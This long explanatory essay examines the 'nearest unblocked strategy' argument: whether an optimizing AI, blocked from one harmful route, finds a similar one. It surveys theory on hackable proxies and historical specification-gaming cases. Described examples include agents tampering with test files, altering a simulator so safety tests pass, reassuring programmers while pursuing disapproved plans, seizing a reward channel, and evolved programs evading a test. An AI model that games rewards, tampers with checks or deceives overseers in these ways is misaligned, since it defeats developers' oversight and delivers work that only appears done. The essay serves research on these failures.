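# Nearest unblocked strategy: does an AI system's own search keep finding harmful routes nobody foresaw?

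## The argument, and how an optimizer differs from an accident and an attacker

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a proposed difficulty in controlling artificial intelligence. If developers see an AI system heading for a harmful result and forbid that result, the system may settle on something very similar that the prohibition does not cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem at length in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

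### An AI told to produce happiness

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, which it identifies from the states of human brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers add computing power, it understands the world better and thinks of an option it could not conceive of before, giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and turns to cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the official schedule, and the AI begins planning research into a new drug that isn't on it.

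The programmers then work out a category that covers any psychoactive drug the AI forces on people, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do the forcing. They extend the category to machines, and the AI plans to pay humans to do it. They extend it to humans, taking care not to outlaw the better parts of psychiatric hospitals, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Then the AI becomes too intelligent for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds that it can alter human brains to flood themselves with their own opiates and look after the twitching bodies.

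The programmers in the story fail even though they see every plan before the AI acts on it, and even though the AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits until the end. They fail because they rely on patches. A patch is a rule, penalty or technical barrier that developers add to stop one particular unwanted behaviour.

### The argument in steps

An AI starts with a scoring rule, U₁. Of the options it can conceive of, X₁ scores highest, but the programmers dislike X₁. They add a penalty, P₁, meant to cover the bad part of the option space, so the new rule is U₂ = U₁ − P₁. Under U₂, the AI chooses something acceptable. Its range of options then widens, and the highest-scoring option becomes X₂, which resembles X₁ but differs just enough to escape P₁. The programmers add another penalty, P₂, and the cycle repeats.

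X₂ tends to resemble X₁ because whatever made X₁ score well is often present in similar options too, and the penalty applies only to the options it defines. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 85 and jokes 5. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its score to −10 but leaves cocaine at 85. For jokes to score highest, the programmers must penalize every harmful option that scores above 5, including those the AI cannot yet conceive of. A patch can therefore look like a complete success until the AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, the slides of a talk at Stanford University, called the general pattern a "context disaster", in which the best option in a narrow space is beneficial, but the AI becomes smarter and the best option in the wider space is harmful. He thought nearest unblocked strategies were especially likely to appear in such cases.

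He says only that the new optimum "may" be a near copy of the old one. These steps don't guarantee that the next-best option is harmful or similar to the blocked one, and in some tasks it will be the honest one. How often that happens depends on how the score varies across the options, which has to be studied through both formal theory and experiment.

### What has to be true for the argument to apply

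Yudkowsky names three preconditions. One is that the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or conducts some other search in which options similar to X₁ meet the same criterion that X₁ met. The search need not be good. He imagines a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If that move were forbidden, the program might well move its queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

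The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list every relevant neighbour. Tic-tac-toe is not, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square plays almost like the centre. Nobody can list all the chemicals and tricks that would do roughly what heroin does.

The last condition is that nobody has given the AI a complete specification of what people value in that domain. Chess is a rich domain that doesn't meet this condition. People cannot list all the winning moves, but a chess program has an exact test of which final positions count as wins, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its idea of good play. Happiness has no such test. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the word "poisonous", which seems simple to a person but applies to a set of possible molecules with an extremely complicated boundary. The word "worthless" poses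 the same problem in an instruction such as "make people happy, but not in some weird worthless way". An AI would need no patches if it fully understood "worthless", but otherwise it will misjudge cases that the examples never covered.

He concludes that developers should restrict an AI to strategies they have explicitly approved, rather than allow everything that isn't on a blacklist. He had little evidence at the time. He pointed to people and firms that, when a law blocks a lucrative practice, switch to a similar one that is barely legal, and he conceded that humans are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

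Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the Arbital entry. A system that maximizes some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked to him "totally doomed", and he expected reasonable people to explore other designs. Yudkowsky replied that advanced agents would probably end up maximizing something over a rich space anyway, including agents trained to act in ways people approve of. Christiano has a point about the literal story, since no developer writes a formula for happiness into a language model. But developers do train models to raise measured rewards and repair those rewards when a model exploits them, which is close enough to the story for experiments to be relevant to it.

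Another reply comes from the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, which asks whether people could supply enough example patches for an AI to work out most of the others they would want, including very different ones such as a ban on imprisoning small children. It also warns that the AI might simply learn to manipulate the human. Yudkowsky doubted that any set of examples labelled by people would be broad enough. That doubt now looks like the weakest part of his case. Models trained on enormous quantities of human writing learn a good deal about what people mean by harm and can apply it to cases that no one listed for them, though they may not act on that knowledge while pursuing a score.

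### Terms, and two kinds of search

An optimizer here is any process that searches among options for those scoring highest on some measure, such as a chess program, a training procedure or a language model trying out ways to finish a task. Optimization pressure is how strongly the search favours high scorers, and it grows with the number of options tried and the skill in choosing them. The measure is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, a developer who wants working code may reward a model for passing tests. If the model passes by tampering with the tests, it meets the stated objective but defeats its purpose. This is specification gaming, which researchers call reward hacking when the target is a training reward or a test score.

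A system can search among possible actions and among ways of scoring those actions, and much confusion comes from treating the two searches as one. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes both in game-playing programs. The simplest program gives fixed weights to things like captured pieces and mobility, and plays the move with the greatest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights best separate wins from losses, and plays on with the new ones. After 10 to 20 hours, checkers programs of this kind could beat the people who had programmed them.

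In run-time search, a finished model with fixed weights tries different approaches within one task. Training search tries and reinforces behaviours over many runs, changing the weights. To patch an exploit in training, developers typically alter the reward, and the model that emerges thousands of runs later may have acquired a new exploit without ever detecting that the old one had stopped working. At run time, the patch is more often a blocked network connection, a locked file or an instruction, and the model encounters it mid-task, with the failed attempt still in its context.

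Evidence about one kind of search is therefore weak evidence about the other. A training run that drifts from one exploit to the next does not show that the finished model will look for a way around an error message. Likewise, an agent that gets around an error message may be applying ordinary persistence it learned from legitimate tasks. The happiness story mixes the two kinds of search, because its AI plans at run time but the programmers edit its scoring rule and expand its abilities between rounds, as happens in training.

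### Accidents, attackers and optimizers

Engineers have long dealt with harm that nobody foresaw. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart on November 7, 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the conclusions of a federal board, which found that the designers had provided well for the static forces they usually considered, including those from wind. They had not realized that aerodynamic forces, which had already wrecked lighter and shorter suspension bridges, would affect one of that size. According to the state transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the whole profession shared this "blind spot". The main explanation is torsional flutter, in which the twisting of the deck causes further twisting, though engineers still dispute the exact cause. But wind does not search for flaws in a design,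 or adapt when engineers fix one. The replacement bridge, built with deep open trusses in 1950, is still in use.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, asked whether the disorder that scientists struggle against is an Augustinian devil or a Manichaean one. The Augustinian devil is the absence of order. Understanding it may take all our resources, but it will not change its behavior to thwart us once we do. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win, and who bluffs and changes policy at any sign that we have begun to understand it. Wiener argued that a research physicist has as much time as he needs and can succeed through his best moments, whereas a chess player's results depend on his worst, because an alert adversary will punish a single mistake.

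Burglars and hackers are Manichaean devils, and defending against them is harder than building a bridge, which requires finding only one design that stands up. Yudkowsky writes in *AI safety mindset* that a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack opponents can think of, and a long run of failed attacks does not prove that the next one will fail. But attackers have particular aims and limited time and resources. Yudkowsky grants that a tremendous effort can make a government's online snooping so expensive that it has to send someone to break into the apartment. This is a real gain for the defender, but it is also an example of displacement, a shift to another target, method or route after one has closed.

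An optimizer fits neither of Wiener's descriptions. Unlike the Augustinian devil, it responds to a patch, because lowering the score of one option makes the search return another. It also need not intend to beat anybody, as the Manichaean devil does. Yudkowsky illustrates this with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximizes the number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter pictured the agent's creators controlling that channel and using it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get higher rewards by seizing the channel from them. Yudkowsky does not call this a malfunction, because AIXI would be maximizing its reward as specified.

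The computer scientist Stuart Russell has explained why achieving a high score so often involves harm, in a passage that Yudkowsky (2016) quotes in the notes to his talk. If an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them, and one of them may be something people care about. Wiener had given an example in his 1960 article. A machine that learned to wage nuclear war from war games could win on points at the cost of national survival if the games' rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), in a passage that *Of Gadgets and People* (2012) reproduces, he likened automation to the magic of folk tales, which grants what you ask for, whatever you intended. An optimizer is more like that magic than like either devil, because it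 takes its objective literally.

The likeness is limited because scheming can itself raise a score. In the version of the happiness story that Yudkowsky told at Stanford, the AI realizes that its programmers will disapprove of its plan, so it behaves in ways that reassure them. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* explains more generally that searches people want to run contain smaller searches they would prefer not to run. A sufficiently capable agent looking for any way to fetch the coffee will also look for ways to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. An outside observer could find it hard to tell such an agent from an attacker.

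### Four claims to test

People who cite the argument often bundle several claims together, and the evidence for them differs in kind and in strength.

The narrowest claim is that a blocked system switches to another harmful route. It could instead do the task honestly, fail, or report that it is stuck. To test this claim, an experiment has to measure how often the system took the alternative route before and after the block, because a model that cheats by route B after route A is blocked may have been using B all along.

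A separate and much stronger claim is that the system then keeps going until something outside stops it. Yudkowsky makes the theoretical case in his slides with a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron gives a higher expected score than a 99.9 percent chance, so a strict maximizer always gains from one more precaution. Actual agents, however, have limited time and computation, and may have learned in training when to give up. An agent with no permitted way to stop has little to do except keep trying, so a fair test lets the agent stop or report that it cannot do the task, and records whether it does so.

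Russell thought the worry about AI rests on its ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, not on "evil intent". If so, harm should turn up in tasks where neither the instructions nor the training rewarded harm for its own sake. Finding it there would show that malice isn't necessary, but not what drives the search. The cause might be the wording of the task, a habit of finishing tasks, or a learned tendency to pursue a high score.

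The strongest claim is that the system will do anything to raise its score. This is true by definition for a pure maximizer, except for whatever the scoring rule penalizes. But a trained language model may not be a pure maximizer. It might edit a test file and still refuse to break into another company's server, even when the break-in would score higher. Experiments that offer only minor ways to cheat cannot show whether a model has such a limit, even if it keeps switching from one cheat to another.

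## When blocking one route leads to a similar one: the theory

The argument describes a choice under a constraint. Let A be everything a system could do, B the options its developers have blocked, and S(a) the proxy score of an option a. A perfect optimizer picks

a* = argmax S(a), over every a in A that is not in B,

which is the highest-scoring option that nobody has blocked. Harm doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so whether the next winner is harmful depends on what else happens to score well.

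### Counting the patches

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. Overwriting the test file scores 100. Writing a fake program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers scores 98. The best honest repair scores 70, because some of the bugs are too hard to fix. If the developers lock the test file, an agent that maximizes its score will write the fake program, because it loses only 2 points that way and would lose 30 with the honest repair.

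Now add four more harmful options that score 95, 91, 84 and 76, and one that scores 62. If the developers patch whichever cheat the agent is using at the time, they need six patches before the honest repair wins. After the first five, the score has dropped from 100 to 76 but the agent is still cheating. Nobody ever has to patch the option at 62. Patching works once

highest S(a) among unblocked harmful options < highest S(a) among unblocked honest options.

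Developers can also raise the right-hand side. Better debugging tools that raise the honest repair to 85 would cut the number of patches from six to four. A clumsy patch can increase the number needed. If a ban on editing certain files rules out the best honest repair and leaves one that scores 60, the option at 62 needs a patch too. The developers could also reward the agent for reporting that it can't finish, but they would have to set that reward carefully. A reward of 80 would beat the harmful option at 76 but also the honest repair at 70, so the agent would give up on work it could mostly have done.

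The next winner will tend to resemble the last one only if similar options score similarly. If each step away from the best option lowers the score by at most 1 point, then everything within 30 steps of it scores more than 70, and a ban that covers only the options within 5 steps leaves many similar ones that score higher than the honest repair. For the harm to recur this way, those similar options must also be harmful. Where similar options can have very different scores, the next winner could be a quite different kind of cheat, or the honest repair.

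### Why a longer list of patches may not be enough

A patch changes the proxy, which raises the question of whether enough patches could make a bad proxy safe. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose proxy depends on only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

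Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each attribute has a value of at least zero, and the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The system maximizes the proxy by raising those two to about 7.1 each and letting the others drop to zero. The proxy score rises from 10 to about 14, while the real total falls from 20 to about 14.

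Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little further to increase one that the proxy includes. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for the person's utility to fall without limit as the minimums of the missing attributes are lowered. The condition is roughly that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable.

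In this model, a penalty for low diversity adds a third attribute to the proxy. The theorems still apply because the proxy still omits the community's well-being. In the example with a floor at zero, the patch raises the three counted attributes to about 5.8 each, and the real total recovers to 17. But if well-being can fall far below zero, that loss can outweigh the gain. The benefit of a patch therefore depends on how much damage the system can do through the attributes the proxy still omits.

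These results assume that the robot maximizes a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. They prove that the person keeps gaining if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Frequent updating is a kind of patching, so this result partly supports patching. However, the robot must not interfere with the updates, and if it may waste resources, the only way to guarantee safety is to switch it off at once and gain nothing.

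A more cautious question is whether improving a proxy score could ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

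That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 on the two-room proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the available policies include a continuous range with room to vary in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and two such sums can agree about every pair of policies in such a range only if their weights point the same way. With a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, subject to a small technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds.

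A patched reward is still a proxy, so the theorem applies to it no matter how many patches it contains. But one reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, and that pair may be harmless. A robot that maximizes the two-room proxy will clean the attic and the bedroom every day, and skipping the kitchen doesn't increase its reward unless cleaning it would take time from the other rooms. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem shows that patches almost never make a proxy perfectly safe, which is a much weaker claim than that a patched system will go on doing harm.

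A small error in a proxy can still have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models a proxy that slightly rewards reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The agent that maximizes its average proxy reward stays in that state forever.

None of this shows how many patches would be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to an answer. It agrees that a developer can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but says the difficulty is the number of possible failures. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

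They prove a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. The developer needs a list of roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, the list might run to millions or billions of entries, and each entry might take up terabytes.

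The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a value, and argue that the bound could stay just as large. But they still assume that nothing learned about one group applies to another. Language models do generalize some knowledge of harm in this way, so the astronomical figure depends on ruling out the most promising remedy. The theorem also concerns an objective fixed in advance, whereas developers can revise theirs as they go.

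An agent's predictions can be flawed as well as its reward. If it plans with a faulty model of the world, it may prefer an action that works only in that model to one that is actually better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable over large sets of policies. Unlike with rewards, limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful safe model exists. Patching the reward wouldn't fix these errors.

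### Why search differs from chance

Suppose that one route in 1,000 is harmful and unblocked. A single random draw has a 0.1 percent chance of picking such a route, but 1,000 independent draws have about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). If developers halve the share to one in 2,000, the chance over 1,000 draws falls only to about 39 percent, and doubling the number of draws raises it back to about 63 percent. To make 1,000 draws as safe as one draw was at first, developers would have to reduce the share to about one in a million.

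This is a problem for any safety margin sized for random variation. A beam twice as strong as it needs to be will rarely fail, because very heavy loads are rare and no more likely to fall on weak beams than on strong ones. Halving the number of bad routes gives much less protection against a system that tries a thousand routes and keeps the best. A test that samples a model's ordinary behaviour measures the risk from a single output, but developers may then deploy the model in a process that generates many.

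*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that is rare in a base model may become common once optimization favours it. Marklund and colleagues find a similar contrast in their model, where random behaviour is safe and causing a catastrophe requires competence. An agent that acted at random on the grid's software would struggle even to get a change accepted.

The 63 percent figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A model that produces a thousand variations on one idea may run little more risk than a model that tries the idea once. But if there are exactly 1,000 routes and the system never repeats one, it is certain to find the harmful route by its thousandth attempt. A system that learns from near misses could find it much sooner.

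An optimizer that finds a harmful route keeps it only if it scores higher than the best honest one, and a longer search may also find better honest routes. If the coding agent's thousand attempts include a real repair that scores 99, the optimizer keeps that repair instead of the fake program, which scores 98. The danger is greatest where cheating can score higher than any honest work, as in a task that is very hard or impossible.

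### Where the argument fails, and the replies

Some domains are small enough to check in full. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse defences against outside attackers, but their mathematics also applies to a list of harmful routes. Suppose each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding each of N unresolved routes, and every repair works and lasts. The chance that any route remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 routes and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds give 95 percent confidence that none is left.

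But a finite domain can still be enormous. If testers can check only one random route per round, a million routes require about 17 million rounds for the same confidence. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the domain keeps growing, defenders may eventually cover every particular attack but still have some attack uncovered at every moment. This matters because an optimizer needs only one uncovered attack that scores well.

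Giving an agent more tools can cause this kind of growth. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that each new tool can interact with a fixed fraction of the others and that every interaction adds something to check. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that maintains two checks per tool covers 36 percent of them with 10 tools and 4 percent with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They also prove that an optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses. The proof assumes that each item needs a separate check, but one broad rule, such as a ban on touching anything outside the project folder, could cover thousands of interactions.

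In his 2017 post on learning patches, Stuart Armstrong hoped a system could learn broad rules of that sort. In his example, the owners of a cleaning robot forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and the robot ought to work out that it shouldn't break any vases. In the terms used here, the system would extend B to options that nobody had listed.

The standard reply is that the learned rule is another proxy, and the search will find its mistakes. If 1,000 harmful options outscore the honest one and the rule catches 99 percent of them, ten remain and the optimizer takes the highest-scoring one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and no rule based on that score alone could separate them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026),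 many generated patches addressed the wording of an exploit but not how it worked, so the exploitation continued.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, offer a modern version of the idea. Their method trains an agent on a flawed reward and collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and a reference policy's. It uses these preferences to learn a correction to the reward, then retrains the agent. Each round therefore targets the agent's current exploit. They prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. The proof assumes error-free preferences over every relevant pair of behaviours, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

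In simulations of traffic, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and a small grid world, all using simulated preferences, the method matched or beat every competing method by the end. But when the researchers optimized the repaired insulin reward for longer, performance eventually got worse. A correction may therefore stop working as optimization pressure increases.

I would not carry the arithmetic about ten survivors too far, though.

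It assumes that the rule's mistakes are scattered at random, but whether a system gets the whole family right or much of it wrong depends on whether it has learned why people object to broken vases. A learned rule also only has to cover the harmful options that outscore the honest one, which makes generalization the most likely way for patching to succeed.

Developers can instead list what a system may do and block everything else, as Yudkowsky recommended. An option nobody has thought of is then blocked by default, so a more capable system gains nothing by thinking of it. This removes the step in the argument where the range of options widens after the patch.

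However, the list has to describe actions narrowly, because an entry like "run code" permits almost anything a computer can do. Harmless actions can also combine into harmful plans. An agent with 20 permitted actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, too many for anyone to approve individually. A strict list also excludes good ideas that its writers didn't think of, which lowers the best honest score. Such a list suits a system with a narrow job better than a general assistant.

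The last answer is to search less hard. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimizing even a proxy that contains very little information can beat uninformed behaviour if the optimization pressure is low enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already limit the pressure by penalizing a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, or by stopping training early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as the pressure increases, so once it has risen and begun to fall, more pressure won't raise it again. But developers can find the turning point only if they can measure the true reward, because the proxy score keeps rising past it.

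Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers among the alternatives to full optimization. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction of the options that a trusted process would generate, instead of taking the best one. Suppose the trusted process produces a harmful option once in 1,000 draws and the quantilizer picks from the top tenth. Even if every harmful option lands in that tenth, the chance of picking one is 1 percent. Taking the best of 1,000 draws could raise that chance to 63 percent.

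The limit lowers the agent's score, which gives developers a reason to loosen it, and the guarantee depends on how safe the trusted process is. The risk also grows with use. If the risk is 1 percent per task, an agent that completes 100 independent tasks has about a 63 percent chance of taking a harmful route at least once.

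## Early cases from evolved programs and game-playing agents

Researchers were patching exploits and finding new ones in their place long before large language models existed. Most of the famous stories are of little use here because they end at the first exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells one about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The story shows that the game's score was a poor proxy for winning, but not what the agent would have done if someone had closed the lagoon.

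### Eurisko and the naval wargame

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Lenat (1983) tried it in eight domains, including number theory, chip design and the design of naval fleets. The fleets were for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players designed their own ships within set limits.

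Eurisko simulated battles between candidate fleets and changed the designs according to the results. Lenat, quoted in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, recalled that the changes were random at first. Then patterns appeared (more armour and smaller ships were better), and the program turned them into new heuristics.

The rules required each player to hold back part of the fleet's tonnage as fuel tenders. One heuristic led Eurisko to consider using warships as the tenders. A front-line ship with moderate damage could then swap places with a fresh warship in the rear. The rules allowed the swap, but players had used it only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate. Eurisko's fleet won, and the directors changed the rules for 1982 so that ships could no longer trade places so quickly.

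Lenat (1983) writes in a companion article that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Lenat entered and won again in 1982.

The two tricks are similar, since both get a damaged ship out of the line before it weakens the rest. This similarity supports the argument, though less strongly than it appears to. The rule change opened new loopholes, and a program that had never seen the old rules might have found the same ones. Lenat also worked alongside Eurisko and gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the design, so the search was partly his. Nobody was cheating, since players were supposed to win by any design the rules allowed, and only the directors had reason to object.

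### Virtual creatures bred to jump

In digital evolution, a computer copies a population of programs or designs with random changes and breeds from the more successful ones. Researchers often measure success with a fitness function, a score they choose. The process does not plan ahead or model what the researcher wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from the field, and its authors include the researchers who experienced the next two.

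In the first case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop legs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

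Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but now and then it also produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower would now score nothing, because its lowest block never leaves the ground.

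Some creatures in the next experiments scored almost ten times higher. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks balanced on a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

This is the clearest match for the argument among the early cases. The tower had scored well because it was tall. Krcah's new measure ruled out standing still but not being tall, so a tall creature could still score well if its foot left the ground. But many of his creatures jumped, and the towers appeared only occasionally under the first measure, so even a flawed score often led to the intended behaviour.

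### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University works with Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves and compete for space. Programs that perform certain computing tasks run faster and so leave more copies. For a study of high mutation rates, Ofria wanted to stop the programs from getting faster so that he could study separately how well they withstood harmful mutations. He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a test environment isolated from the rest of the population. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

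Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test, then replicated faster than their parents once they were back in the population. This required no understanding of the test, because it selected for the behavior by deleting every faster mutant that kept replicating and sparing those that happened to stop.

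Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so the organisms could no longer recognize the test. This helped, but the rates kept rising. The organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped them up. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could then benefit from the task afterwards, whereas one that always performed it would always have been caught.

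The third attempt worked. Ofria tracked replication rates down each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Both earlier versions had used a short trial to predict how fast an organism would replicate later. The third measured replication in the population itself, so there was no difference between test and ordinary life for a mutant to exploit.

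Most people who know this story have probably heard only its beginning. Discover (2005) reported that the organisms had learned to play dead and quoted Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting". In its version, the organisms stop processing numbers rather than stop replicating. More importantly, it omits the random inputs and the third patch, which worked. Dharna and colleagues' retelling, 21 years later, omits them too. A reader of either account would therefore take the case as proof that patches fail.

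### What the collections contain

Lehman and colleagues wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and others compiled a broader list of specification gaming, which they described in a 2020 article. The list draws on earlier lists and contributions from researchers. It generally has a separate entry for each exploit, so it is a good catalogue of flawed objectives but a poor record of what happened after someone fixed them.

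Krakovna also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, an August 2026 sequel to the 2018 collection. Researchers told 16 of its 26 anecdotes first-hand for the paper, and the rest come from publications, interviews and blog posts. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone because they wanted behaviour that had surprised people who were studying something else.

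Eight of the 26 anecdotes describe a fix, and in six of those no later exploit follows. A robot trained on human judgments learned to hold its claw between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object, and the researchers added visual cues that helped people judge depth. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned rewards for seeing new screens, so it stayed in the first town watching animated flowers and water until its developer raised the threshold for novelty. A controller for an experimental fusion reactor kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

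The other two anecdotes report a later exploit, but neither is a clear example. In a game of hide-and-seek, OpenAI's hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized agents for leaving it. Later the hiders found they could push ramps out through the new walls, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters. These exploits were new, but they bore little resemblance to running away, and the fix had never hampered the seekers, who found one of them.

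In the remaining anecdote, agents controlled small armies in the game StarCraft II. Some earned rewards for damage, so they let enemy shields recover to damage them again. Others walked out of the area the researchers' software controlled, and the game's built-in AI took over their army and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues write at one point that the second exploit came after a patch for the first. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, places the second exploit in "the first experiments", which did not use the extra rewards for damage. If he is right, the patch did not cause the switch to the second exploit.

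The 2018 collection is harder to count because it often puts several stories under one heading. At least three stories include a new exploit after a fix: Krcah's creatures, Ofria's organisms and a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. In the carbon case, the computer scientist William Punch used an energy model from physicists, and evolution placed every atom at the same point. The physicists patched the model, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. At least six other stories end with a fix that apparently held, including those of Sims's falling creatures and the video-game robots that had learned to wiggle up walls.

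Several of the successful fixes removed the means of cheating instead of penalizing one use of it. The reactor's controller could no longer reach the coils. In another case from 2024, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills they required. The first model added comments listing skills that the puzzles did not need, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers then showed the labelling model only the code. Krcah's revised measure, by contrast, still let his creatures grow as tall as before.

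### How much such cases can prove

These cases show that a search can find harmful or unwanted routes without an agent that intends to find them. Random mutation and selection got past two versions of Ofria's test, although no organism had a goal or any knowledge of him.

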